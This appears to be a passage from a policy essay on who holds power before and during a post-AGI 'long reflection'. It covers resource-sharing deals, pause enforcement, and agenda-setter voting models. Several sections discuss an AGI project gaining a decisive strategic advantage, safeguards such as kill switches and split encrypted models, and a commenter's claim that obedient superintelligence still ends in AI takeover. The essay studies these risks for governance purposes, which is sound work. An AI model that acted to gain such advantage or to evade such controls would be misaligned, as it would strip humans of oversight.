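Waiting can do harm on average even when the odds are as likely to become more even as less even. Suppose they are 80 to 20 today and are equally likely to move to 90 to 10 or to 70 to 30. With square roots, 32 per cent is left to divide today. Tomorrow it will be either 18 or 42 per cent, which averages 30. Moorhouse proves that the average also falls from any other starting odds in his model, as long as both sides update rationally on the same information.

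It is less clear that delay helps the stronger side in bargaining. In Moorhouse's version, if the parties always split the gains evenly, the weaker side wants to settle early and the stronger side has reason to hold out. With square roots, that reason disappears because an even split gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning, which does not change on average. Moorhouse adds that the weaker side could always offer a larger share to settle now, because an early deal leaves more to divide. If the sides never settle, everything goes to the eventual winner, who may not be the side that leads today.

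Whether a deal benefits both sides depends on the assumptions. If both sides valued resources in proportion to their amount, each would demand a share equal to its chance of winning, and neither would gain from a deal. Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If the United States and China each put their own chance of winning at 80 per cent, each demands 64 per cent of the resources, and no division can satisfy both. A short wait might then help, because new evidence could make them less confident.

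### Unknown wealth and unknown ethics

People can also gain by trading before they know how rich the future will be. In one example from the Forethought paper, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the future is rich and 10 if it is poor, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie is risk-neutral and Bob is risk-averse. Bob promises Annie 30 units if the future is rich, and Annie promises Bob 8 if it is poor. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. Bob's average falls, but he will have more if the future is poor, so his position is now as good to him as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6. If they waited until they knew the outcome, whoever had to give up units would refuse the trade.

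Moorhouse's remaining deals depend on uncertainty about ethics or theory. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the totalist view of population ethics is correct. Ava thinks resources would do 100 times as much good if it is correct as they would if it is not. Ben values resources equally in either case. Each will have 50 units either way. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if totalism is correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it is not. By their own measures, Ava's expected value rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's rises from 50 to 50.4.

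A successful long reflection would end this deal, because once people knew whether totalism was correct, either Ava or Ben would have nothing to gain from it. Moorhouse argues that such deals tend to move resources towards people who act on the true moral view, whatever it turns out to be. But if Ava trades only with Ben, she can at most double what she holds in the case she cares about. Even in a large market, she can multiply her expected impact by no more than about ten, because there is only a one in ten chance that totalism is correct.

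Ava and Ben also need someone to settle the question. Moorhouse suggests an AI model from a developer they both trust. They would agree beforehand on the wording of the question, the date and the fairness tests the model must pass. This might work well, but it would give considerable influence to whoever supplied the model.

Who can make these deals depends on how people come to own the new resources. If governments auction rights to sunlight or stars, Annie and Bob can stake the money they have now and leave it with a third party. Governments might instead give every citizen an equal share after the intelligence explosion. Most people would then receive their wealth too late to stake it, and Moorhouse thinks common-law courts would probably not enforce a promise to hand it over. So the deals that are easiest to enforce favour people who are already rich.

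### Guardrails

Moorhouse mainly worries that people will make enormous commitments before they are wise enough. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave all its citizens equal vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A few insiders became extremely wealthy. An early market in claims on future resources could favour incumbents in the same way, particularly if they were the first to understand what the claims were worth.

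The Forethought paper proposes several guardrails. A test could exclude people who do not understand what they are signing. Courts could cancel a deal if one party had badly misjudged it, given what people could have known at the time. Courts would have to be more generous than they are now, since poor judgement alone does not usually release anyone from a contract. The parties could also include a clause that cancels the deal if a future AI model finds it badly conceived. Moorhouse admits that these guardrails would not perfectly separate good deals from bad ones, and he would introduce the most promising guardrails gradually.

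He also suggests a cap, so that nobody could stake more than, say, 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources. Even a tight cap could preserve much of the benefit. In the square-root example at even odds, suppose the winner gives the loser 10 per cent. Each side's expected value is then 0.5 × √0.9 + 0.5 × √0.1, or about 0.63, compared with 0.5 with no deal and about 0.71 with an equal division. Transferring a tenth of the resources therefore achieves nearly two thirds of the gain from an equal division, because a small share is worth so much to someone who would otherwise have nothing.

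He also proposes confining early deals to the ownership of resources and leaving open what people will do with them. A society could then settle how to share power while nobody knew who would win, and postpone the question of what is valuable until it understood more.

### Whether the winner would keep the deal

A side that readily promises to share when the odds are even has much to lose by keeping that promise after it wins. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of the paper, replied that it was dangerous to assume the winner would honour such deals. The reader wrote that history is full of powerful parties that broke earlier agreements.

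The United States and China have no higher authority to enforce a treaty between them, and a state that could take everything by breaking the treaty need not fear sanctions or a bad reputation. To address this, Moorhouse suggests that the two might grow at the same pace, so that neither could ever win by a single betrayal. Each would have to watch the other closely, as the two sides did under the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War, but a country that could build the decisive technology in secret would escape this check.

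The two sides could also sign for a limited period and renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one side is much stronger when the agreement expires, it can demand much better terms, and both may race to become the stronger side.

Advanced AI might make stronger commitments possible. Each country could install systems that would punish it for breaking the deal, or the two could jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce its terms. They could also merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy. Moorhouse is fairly unsure whether any of this would work, although he is more hopeful than not. He notes that a deal can be worth making even if it might not last.

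The square-root example supports him up to a point. Suppose two sides with even odds of winning promise to share equally, and both are equally likely to break the promise if they win. A broken promise only returns them to the original gamble, so they lose nothing by signing unless they gave something up to get the deal. But an honest side loses by signing with a dishonest one. It shares when it wins and gets nothing when it loses, which is worth 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.35, compared with 0.5 for no deal. It should sign only if it thinks the other side is at least 41 per cent likely to keep its word.

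A deal may also fail because the world has changed so much that its terms no longer make sense. The parties may not be able to list the possible outcomes in advance. Contract law handles such surprises in several ways. A contract can set a broad standard instead of a precise duty, require the parties to renegotiate, or send disputes to a third party. Courts may also release people from their duties if circumstances change drastically. In each case, someone makes part of the decision later, with more knowledge, but within limits that the parties or the law set beforehand.

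In law, an option is a contract that stops one party from withdrawing an offer while the other decides. Outsiders have no such protection during an ordinary wait, so their options stay open only as long as the people in power allow it.

On the EA Forum, where Moorhouse posted his summary as finm (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that the parties might specify only general principles and trust wiser successors to interpret them fairly. This would reduce the risk of committing people to foolish terms, but it would also give a powerful successor much more room to interpret the deal in its own favour. Flexibility is therefore safest when somebody else can check how the stronger side uses it.

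Others in the same discussion doubted that sharing was the right aim. The commenter OscarD feared that two rival powers would threaten each other, fight, or waste resources in a race to settle space. He preferred a joint superintelligence in which both countries' values had some influence. Michael Dickens's proposal was also an early deal, but its purpose was to delay superintelligence. He thought that if the two countries could cooperate at all, they should agree not to build it until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe.

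Moorhouse's basic argument for early deals is that both parties improve their prospects and nobody else suffers. This is doubtful when the two strongest countries are making a deal over nearly everything that anyone will ever own, because most people live in neither country. If one of the two was certain to take everything anyway, a deal between them might leave the rest of the world no worse off. But if a wider settlement was still possible, an early deal between the two could rule it out.

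## Who governs during the interim

If every government agreed to postpone superintelligence for a century, a laboratory that carried on in secret could gain an enormous advantage. Somebody would have to inspect data centres, track shipments of computer chips and punish anyone who cheated. The inspectors would need these powers from the first day of the wait, so people would have to decide who holds those powers before doing any of the reflecting that the wait was for.

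### The order of decisions

Stocker's main argument against the long reflection rests on this problem of sequence. In Ord's plan, humanity first makes itself safe and then works out what is valuable. Stocker doubts that it can finish the first job without settling much of the second. His clearest example is nuclear war, where the weapons are well understood and the danger comes from politics. He thinks removing that danger would require a radically different political order, perhaps a global government or a single dominant state with a nuclear monopoly. But whether to have a world government is surely one of the questions a long reflection ought to consider.

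The objection is serious only if such decisions are hard to undo. If people could easily abolish a world government after a century, they would lose much less by creating one too early. Stocker accepts this. He thinks people may be able to repair environmental damage, but doubts they could reverse some political reforms or a fundamental change in human nature. He mentions human nature because MacAskill had suggested that people might enhance their own intelligence before reflecting, a step they would presumably also want to think about first. The EA Forum encyclopedia includes a more general version of the objection, that people often have to give up some moral options to reduce existential risk.

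The new order could also influence the reflection without censoring anyone. Stocker asks whether philosophers who depended on a political order for their safety would judge it fairly. If Aristotle defended slavery because his society relied on it, these philosophers might defend their own society just as blindly. For example, if people had reached the long reflection by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, its philosophers would have a strong motive to conclude that those systems didn't matter.

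Stocker then argues that only authoritarian institutions could keep the wait going. A group that expects a great reward for being first into the galaxy has a selfish reason to leave early. Others who foresee this will expect the wait to fail, which gives them less reason to wait themselves. He concludes that if everyone knew this, they would put the chance of completing the reflection at zero. This conclusion is too strong, because a group gains nothing by trying to leave if the others can stop it or punish it heavily enough.

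But the arithmetic supports him when the wait is very long. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody breaks the wait, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years. To have a 90 per cent chance, it needs an annual risk below about 1 in 95,000, while a ten-year wait needs only about 1 in 95. So the enforcer has to be far more effective if the wait is long.

Stocker thinks the best reply to his argument is that the reflection could be short. He cites an estimate that all the humans who have ever lived have together performed about 10³⁶ mental operations. A computer the size of a planet could in principle perform 10⁴² a second, so it would match them in about a millionth of a second. If moral philosophy is mostly computation, such a machine might finish the reflection within days, and nobody would have to keep the world unchanged for ten thousand years.

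He replies that somebody would have to build the machine first, and humanity could make a disastrous choice while they were building it. The same reply applies to MacAskill's later suggestion that superintelligence could shorten the reflection. A shorter wait needs less policing, but the most important period might then be the one before the machine is ready, when its builders decide what to ask it and who will hear the answer.

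### How much change a pause must prevent

In 2021, Hanson disputed a different assumption, that irreversible decisions are rare and easy to recognise. He pointed out that many small local choices are correlated across people and over time. For example, families buy cars, shops move out of town and councils build roads. After a few decades the whole country depends on cars, though no one ever decided that it should, and it could go back only at enormous cost. Hanson thinks such changes are common.

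If he is right, the enforcer would have to do far more than prevent nuclear wars, asteroid strikes and pandemics, which an agency could do while leaving most of life alone. To prevent every practically irreversible change for centuries, it would have to supervise where people live, what they buy and how they bring up their children. Hanson says coordination this strong and intrusive would deserve the name "world government".

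Hanson adds that such a regime would alter how people view change. People who grew up in a static world of philosophical debate might come to regard it as proper, even ideal. The regime would gain supporters simply by lasting, and if a small group could also veto its end, it might continue for ever. If people adapt easily to a static society, that is a reason to take Hanson's worry seriously, although one could object that people managed well enough for most of human history, when technology hardly changed.

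Defenders of the long reflection can reply that they want to prevent much less than this. They could forbid only what is irreversible in principle, such as extinction, and let cities, customs and most technologies develop. Ord's version is similar, since it delays only the most radical steps.

This reply greatly reduces what the enforcer has to do, but somebody must still decide which changes count as irreversible. Given unlimited money and cooperation, people could reverse almost anything short of extinction, so a strict test would forbid almost nothing. A looser test that took account of how hard a change is to reverse would again cover many of the changes Hanson had in mind. For example, any patient could give up a drug that stops ageing, but a society would find it extremely hard to take the drug away from everyone once they expected to live for centuries. An official would have to rule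 on such cases, and an incumbent could easily call any change that threatened his position irreversible.

Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few limited areas for a limited time, which is closer to what campaigners for a pause on AI now propose. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour halting frontier AI development until the field has good reason to think it can continue without catastrophe, which they say could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. They want governments to prepare by building an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand.

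Inspectors could monitor a pause on training frontier AI models without supervising the whole of society. Training such a model currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide, and states already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. But if better methods allowed people to train dangerous systems on far fewer chips, inspectors who began with a few hundred data centres would have to search many more places, and might need much wider powers thirty years later.

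Barnett and Scher compared a halt with three alternatives and rated the main dangers of each. They judged a halt to carry a low risk of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war. Although they strongly support a halt, they rated its risk of bad lock-in as "mid", the same as for today's light regulation and lower than the "high" they gave to an American national project.

A halt would probably also depend on today's leading powers. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict large training runs and dangerous research. A halt would be unlikely to work if either country refused to join, but relying on them leaves two incumbents in power during the interim. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* goes further and claims that the global governance needed to enforce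 a pause would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. Supporters can answer that this risk is lower because governments would abandon the pause before they submitted to a tyranny, but that willingness would also make a long pause less likely to last.

### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill recognised part of this problem in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thinks a society that let events take their course would not keep its values open, because the cultures that grew fastest or fought best would spread whether or not their values were better. To let reason and empathy decide instead, people would have to protect certain conditions, including free speech and a variety of political experiments. People must therefore lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What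 We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he says that if lock-in will happen either way, people should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory".

Fixing some rules can keep later outcomes open, as a constitution does when it sets how elections are held so that the results can vary. But such rules can still favour some people over others. MacAskill considers international norms or laws to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. India and China would reach such a limit long before a small, rich country did. A country at the limit would also have to turn immigrants away, even though MacAskill regards migration as some evidence about which societies are better to live in.

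Hanson reviewed MacAskill's book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. MacAskill fears that a single power will take over the world and use AI to preserve its values indefinitely. Hanson replied that any central body strong enough to promote a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could become that power. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a body than under open competition.

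But Hanson also doubts that a long life makes anyone's values stable. Firms, cities and nations outlive their members, and their values often change greatly. By that reasoning, the guardians of the long reflection might not preserve their original values either. This is only partly reassuring, because a government whose values have changed can still be impossible to remove. It might begin by protecting debate and later come to care mainly about order, while keeping the same power over everyone else.

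### From a project board to a world government

A group that never set out to govern anyone might also hold power during the interim. *AGI and World Government* (2026), which Forethought describes as a work in progress, explains how the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice.

1. The project learns to make its AGI follow instructions, so it must decide whose instructions count. The most obvious plan is to give the AGI a written constitution and let the project's governing board settle unclear cases and change the text.
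2. By default, the board then has ultimate control of the AGI and of the later systems the project builds.
3. If the intelligence explosion is large enough, AGI quickly leads to superintelligence. Unless others step in fast, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate over 99 per cent of the economy, rapidly build an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival system.
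4. At that point, the project determines what happens next for the world. It could return power to others, for instance by publishing its models, "but that would be the project's choice".

In this scenario, the board members end up with the final word on everything, without anyone having to stage a coup, because nobody is left who can overrule them. They may have joined to supervise a research project.

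Forethought calls the details speculative. They depend on how fast AI progresses, how long that progress lasts, and how far the leading project can get without outside help. If rivals catch up within months, or if new factories take years to build, the board will be one powerful body among several. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more force and can take it over. A national government faces no stronger power at home, but other countries might still obtain a copy of the models by threatening war or withholding equipment essential for making chips.

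Forethought nevertheless prefers a coalition of democratic governments to a single one, because the partners could oppose any member that became authoritarian. A footnote in the LessWrong version, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, gives a very simplified model in which each leader has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian aims, and n leaders would have to cooperate to turn the project into an autocracy. The chance that all n have such aims is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16 per cent for four countries.

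This estimate assumes that the leaders' aims are independent. If there is a 2 per cent chance that a shared crisis would make all four favour emergency rule, the total risk is at least 2 per cent, more than twelve times as high. A coalition best protects its members from one another, but it is also the hardest arrangement for the rest of the world to resist. Forethought points out that it would have more military power than a single country, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer countries to oppose it.

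Forethought would not give all countries a say through a global democracy, partly because the United States would probably refuse. It also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. But the number of people represented is a poor measure of moral diversity, because another hundred million Americans would probably add fewer new moral views than the first hundred million Indians. Forethought has a more direct reason for caution in a survey of 24 countries, where 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

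### An interim with an end date

Forethought's main remedy is to make the arrangement explicitly temporary. The members would agree in advance to renegotiate it after a fixed number of years, as those of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. As with the long reflection, the hope is that more thought and help from advanced AI will enable people to design a better world government.

During the interim, each country would have a fixed share of the votes. Forethought rejects allocating votes by population because a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens or raising children with robots. It also rejects one vote per country, since about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. It admits that fixed shares could become badly out of proportion to population. If two countries start with equal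 populations and equal votes, and one grows tenfold, each of its citizens will have a tenth of the voting power of a citizen in the other. Fixed shares also preserve the balance of power on the day of signing.

A companion piece, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The remaining 33 per cent would be open to other countries. Companies could also buy part of this share, but would receive no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as amending the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

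On these figures, the United States could take ordinary decisions alone. In the footnote's model, n would be 1 for those decisions and the risk would return to 20 per cent. For major decisions, the United States would need partners, but nobody could outvote it, since all the others together have only 48 per cent. Forethought acknowledges that the plan lets the United States entrench its dominance in AI and underrepresents most of the world's people. It argues that the United States might not accept less, and that the realistic alternative may be an American project with no foreign votes. Compared with such a project, the treaty would reduce an incumbent's power.

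The draft requires a definitive arrangement within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. Choosing that committee is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently pick its members alone. The draft also has no rule for what happens if there is no agreement by the deadline. The interim arrangement would presumably continue.

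### Who could make the holder renegotiate

The deadline is a bigger weakness than the voting rules. In Forethought's own scenario, AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, so the talks could begin after the strongest member has gained a decisive advantage.

Suppose the interim arrangement is worth 52 units to its strongest member and a new settlement would be worth 30, so signing means giving up 22. If the other members can impose a loss of 40 by cutting off its supply of chipmaking machines, refusing would leave it with 12, so it signs. A few years later, it may be able to make those machines itself. If the others can then impose a loss of only 5, refusing would leave it with 47, and it has no selfish reason to sign. In general, threats will make a selfish member renegotiate only if the others can impose a loss greater than what it would give up by signing.

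Forethought lists such threats among the reasons for the United States to join an international project. For example, the Netherlands could withhold the machines used to make advanced chips, and other countries could close their markets to American AI products. These threats are strongest before the project succeeds, and they might have very little force by the time the interim is due to end.

People inside the country might also lose their influence over its government, because a leader who no longer needed their labour could ignore a general strike. Rulers have often made concessions because they needed workers to keep the economy running and soldiers to obey orders. *How to make the future better* warns that human labour would soon be worthless after AGI, and that one leader could in principle have sole control of a military and a whole economy.

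Forethought's wider proposal includes physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Engineers would encrypt the models and split them into parts, and each founding member would hold one part. The members could also forbid the project from building an AI loyal to a single country or person.

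These measures would make it harder for any member to take over the project early on. They might work less well later, when the strongest member could use superintelligence to get around them. A kill switch is also poorly suited to disputes over votes, because using it would destroy something every member values. Forethought concedes that the United States might reject shared kill switches. In a milder version, each founder could destroy only its own chips. If the United States owned the half on its territory, it would still have half the original computing power after the others destroyed theirs.

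The board might give up power without a fight, as presidents and prime ministers sometimes do after losing elections. Forethought argues that authoritarian ambitions are fairly unusual among democratic leaders. But a defeated president also knows that the army and the courts will obey the winner. The board would face a similar constraint only if its AI systems would stop obeying it on the agreed date and nobody could change this rule beforehand. Under Forethought's most obvious design, the board itself could change the rule.

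A commenter on the LessWrong version rejected the idea of a temporary human government with AGI. They thought that even an obedient superintelligence would lead to an AI takeover, because the humans controlling it could soon choose to become more than human. In their view, humans would remain in charge only if the AGI deleted itself after giving the government the means to prevent another. That government would then have a permanent reason to watch everyone who might build a new one.

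### Long-lived institutions and democracy

An interim government could be easier to accept if the people under it could vote it out. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) defend a related idea, institutional longtermism, which holds that evaluations of institutions should often give significant weight to their very long-term effects. They see legitimacy, the right to rule, as the hardest problem for this view. Depending on the theory, a state has that right only if the governed consent to it, it follows a fair democratic procedure, or it can justify its laws to all reasonable citizens. Few citizens currently vote for longtermist priorities.

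One way around this is to appeal to an emergency. The political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that very high stakes can make unusual powers legitimate, as they did in the COVID-19 pandemic, and that climate change may be a continuing emergency of this kind. Someone could say the same about superintelligence. Schmidt and Barrett doubt that most theorists would accept the argument, and they warn that a perpetual state of emergency should alarm longtermists because it risks totalitarian capture. They also think democracy may serve the distant future better than its rivals. They know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-term goals. It found a strong correlation with democracy, although a correlation cannot show that democracy was the cause.

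Gregory and Maheshwari argue that democracy is incompatible with institutions that serve the distant future, even if trading one for the other might be worthwhile. In their view, democracy depends on four features that concern time, and such institutions would have to replace each of them.

| Feature of democracy | What would replace it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Officials regularly return to the voters | Permanent institutions | A council for future generations with lifetime members |
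| Later majorities can reverse earlier decisions | Entrenched decisions | AI safety rules that need a 90 per cent vote to change |
| Officials answer to the people they govern | Duties to future people, with protection from present voters | A board that can override today's majority |
| The future stays open to political debate | Paths chosen by experts | A panel of AI specialists with binding powers |

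Gregory and Maheshwari ask readers to imagine making the four replacements one at a time. A country with one permanent council can still be a democracy. After all four replacements, it might still hold elections, but voters could no longer remove the officials or reverse the policies that mattered most.

Their critics can deny that longtermists need all this. One reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that longtermists may want a law that only 90 per cent of voters can change, but they do not need one, since a law that a simple majority could repeal would still do some good. A state might spend 10 per cent of its resources on the distant future and decide on the rest in the usual way. Longtermists may also want to leave important decisions to future voters, who will probably know more. This is a convincing defence of Schmidt and Barrett, because "significant weight" does not imply permanent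 councils or rule by experts.

This defence is less convincing for a very long pause. If voters can end the pause at an election every four years, and each time have a 95 per cent chance of keeping it, it has only about a 28 per cent chance of lasting a century. People who want a pause to last for centuries must either accept odds like these or make it hard for voters to end it.

The second course weakens one of the best defences of long-lived laws. Schmidt and Barrett cite the political theorist Ludvig Beckman, who argues that present governments do not rule future people because future people can repeal the laws. If repeal needs 90 per cent of the votes, slightly more than a tenth of the voters can keep a pause in force against the wishes of everyone else. People born during the pause would then live under a decision they did not make and could hardly change.

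But refusing to pause can bind future people even more tightly. If someone builds a superintelligence with fixed goals and the power to protect them, later majorities may be unable to change course by voting. Gregory and Maheshwari want each generation to be free to choose its own future, which is a reason to forbid building such a superintelligence for now. A pause that each generation had to renew would fit their account of democracy better than a permanent one, but it would end if any generation declined to renew it.

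## Who sets the rules for reflecting and for ending the wait

Before a generation can vote on whether to renew a pause, someone has to write the question. Someone also has to write an exit rule specifying who may end the interim and by what majority. A chairman or drafting committee could write both without commanding any soldiers and still decide the result, even though everyone else votes freely.

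### The power to make the only proposal

In the mid-1970s, about twenty-two American states required a referendum on local school taxes and budgets. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled these votes in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, an agenda-setter, here the school board, makes a single proposal that voters can accept or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a default set by law.

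Suppose that possible budgets run from 0 to 10 and that each voter prefers whichever option is closer to his own favourite. The median voter, who has as many people above him as below, wants 4. If the default is 0, he will accept any budget up to 8, because 8 is no further from 4 than 0 is. Everyone who wants more than he does will vote with him. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes, so a board that wants 10 proposes 8 and wins, even though the median voter would rather have had 4.

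A board that wants a budget of 0 proposes nothing, and the budget stays at 0. So the same voters can end up with a budget of 8 or 0, depending on who writes the proposal. In general, if the default q is below the median m, a setter who wants more can get up to 2m − q. The table shows the results when the median voter wants 4.

| Default | Result if the setter wants 10 | Result if the setter wants 0 |
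|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The worse the default is for the voters, the more the setter gains from being the only one who can propose something else. In another of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge, and voters approve a more expensive new one if the old one is in worse condition. They also found that a large majority may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without voters' approval, because rejecting a proposal then no longer means having no schools.

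Oregon later provided a test of the model. Before 1987, many of its school districts had a default budget at or near zero, because the law tied the default to each district's 1916 spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's budget in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with a low default. This matches the model's prediction, though two of the three researchers had devised the model.

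If a pause on AI stays in force until somebody proposes otherwise, whoever holds power in the interim and likes the pause can keep it by not holding a vote. Suppose the options run from 0, where the pause continues in full, to 10, where every restriction goes. If a company that wants no restrictions has the sole right to propose, it can get 8 from voters who wanted 4, because 8 is no further from 4 than 0 is.

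The model assumes that the setter knows what everyone wants and that there is only one vote. Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. But some of the complications it leaves out make the setter stronger. Lupia (1992) identified conditions under which uncertain voters can only choose between the default and the setter's own favourite. The board would then ask for 10 instead of 8. Voters would surely be less certain about the moral future of the galaxy than about a school budget.

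### When the setter can propose again

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, found that extra rounds of voting can give the person who sets the agenda everything she wants, even though voters can reject a bad proposal and wait for a better one. In their model, she makes a new proposal in each round, and whichever option wins the vote becomes the next default. The default after the last round takes effect. The voters look ahead, and the agenda setter cannot commit in advance to any later proposal.

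In their example, the setter likes w best, then x, then y, then z. The default is z, and there are three voters.

| | Favourite | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

All three voters prefer z to w, but the setter can still get w in three rounds:

1. She proposes y. The voters can work out that she will reach w if they accept and x if they refuse. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so y passes.
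2. She proposes x. If the voters refuse, y remains the default and she will get x in the last round. If they accept, she will get w. Voters 1 and 3 vote yes again.
3. She proposes w, and it beats x by two votes to one.

Nobody makes a mistake, and all three voters finish with a policy they like less than the one they started with.

This works if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues show that this condition usually fails when policies differ in only one or two respects, as on the scale from 0 to 10, but almost always holds when they differ in three or more. The decision at the end of a long reflection would cover at least three issues: the size of future populations, the treatment of digital minds and the division of space. If a debate had too few issues to manipulate, the setter could add one that everyone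 thought was settled.

The setter also needs a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which legislators can reopen the question indefinitely, which severely limits the setter's power. They conclude that a setter gains by finding an excuse to fix an end date, as long as it leaves her enough rounds.

### How many votes it takes to leave

Now suppose five members govern a pause and any of them may make proposals. Their favourite points on the scale are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The table shows which defaults are stuck, meaning that no alternative can win enough votes to replace them.

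| Votes needed for a change | Defaults that nobody can move | Members needed to block a change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5 only | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 to 7 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 to 9 | 1 |

If the default is 3, the members at 5, 7 and 9 would all vote for 4, which is enough under simple majority but one vote short under the four-fifths rule. The member at 3 already has what she wants, and the member at 1 wants to move the other way, so the pause stays at 3 although most members want to relax it.

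Under unanimity, it would stay at 1 even if four of the five members wanted a change. A single member's objection is therefore enough to produce what Hanson fears, a regime that survives by veto. The rule protects any starting point from 1 to 9 equally, so the starting point, over which incumbents have the most influence, matters far more than what the members think later.

However, a strict exit rule does not help every setter. If the default is 1 and only the member at 9 can propose, she can get 9 under simple majority, because the member at 5 is indifferent between 1 and 9. Under the four-fifths rule, she also needs the member at 3, so she can get no more than 5. Under unanimity, she gets nothing. High thresholds protect people against a setter who wants change, but they also help a setter who likes the default to keep it.

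### The dispute over unanimity

The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended unanimity as an ideal in their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they compare collective decisions to a factory whose chimney smoke soils the neighbours' laundry. If others can act in the name of the state without your agreement, they can harm you just as the factory harms its neighbours. Only a rule that requires everyone's agreement removes this danger.

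They accepted that unanimity usually takes too much time and effort to reach. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, calls the cost of reaching agreement the only rational economic justification for requiring less than unanimity. It also repeats a question the economist Frank Knight often asked about when it is rational to stop weighing the pros and cons and decide. A society in a long reflection would have to answer that question too.

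The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) distinguishes everyday politics from the choice of the rules that govern it. Unanimity matters most for the choice of rules, and people could unanimously agree to decide everyday matters by majority, so Buchanan's position does not give everyone a veto over every law. On this view, everyone should consent to the rule for ending the wait before the wait begins, but that rule could let a simple majority end it. People might well agree to that if they did not yet know which side they would be on.

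The British philosopher Brian Barry objected to unanimity with the example of passengers in a railway compartment that has no sign about smoking. A single smoker can overrule the rest if smoking is allowed until everyone agrees to stop, and a single non-smoker can if smoking is banned until everyone agrees to allow it. The passengers cannot require everyone's consent for both outcomes, because the air will be either smoky or clear. Rae's *The Limits of Consensual Decision* concludes more generally that consensual decision is logically unattainable and that people remain exposed to the authority of others whatever the rules.

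The same is true of waiting. A society that needs unanimous consent to end a pause does not need anyone's consent to continue it.

Defenders of unanimity can reply that people who would gain from a change could pay those who would lose. But then the payment goes to whoever the default favours. In the estate example, the tenants would have to pay the owner at least the 20 million the land is worth to him, even if his family had stolen it. Some early reviewers of *The Calculus of Consent* thought its emphasis on unanimity would preserve the status quo.

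Rae's argument refutes the idea that unanimity protects everyone equally. It is a weaker objection to Buchanan's proposal that people should agree on the rules beforehand. Such an agreement might produce a much fairer rule for ending the wait than incumbents would write alone. But people born two hundred years into the wait would have had no part in it. The founders would also need to know what happens if they fail to agree, and an incumbent who is content with that outcome can hold out for better terms.

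### Questions that never reach a vote

Those in power can also keep a question from coming to a vote. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) criticised researchers who study power for looking only at disputes that people openly decided. They called it "nondecision-making" when someone limits decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. For example, the council in charge of a long reflection might hold many free debates on population ethics but never schedule one on whether the council should exist.

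This kind of power is hard to observe. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only the bills its members are likely to accept. The bills all become law, but that does not show he has power over Congress. Similarly, an outsider who never asks the council for a debate could be content, or could have decided long ago that asking was useless.

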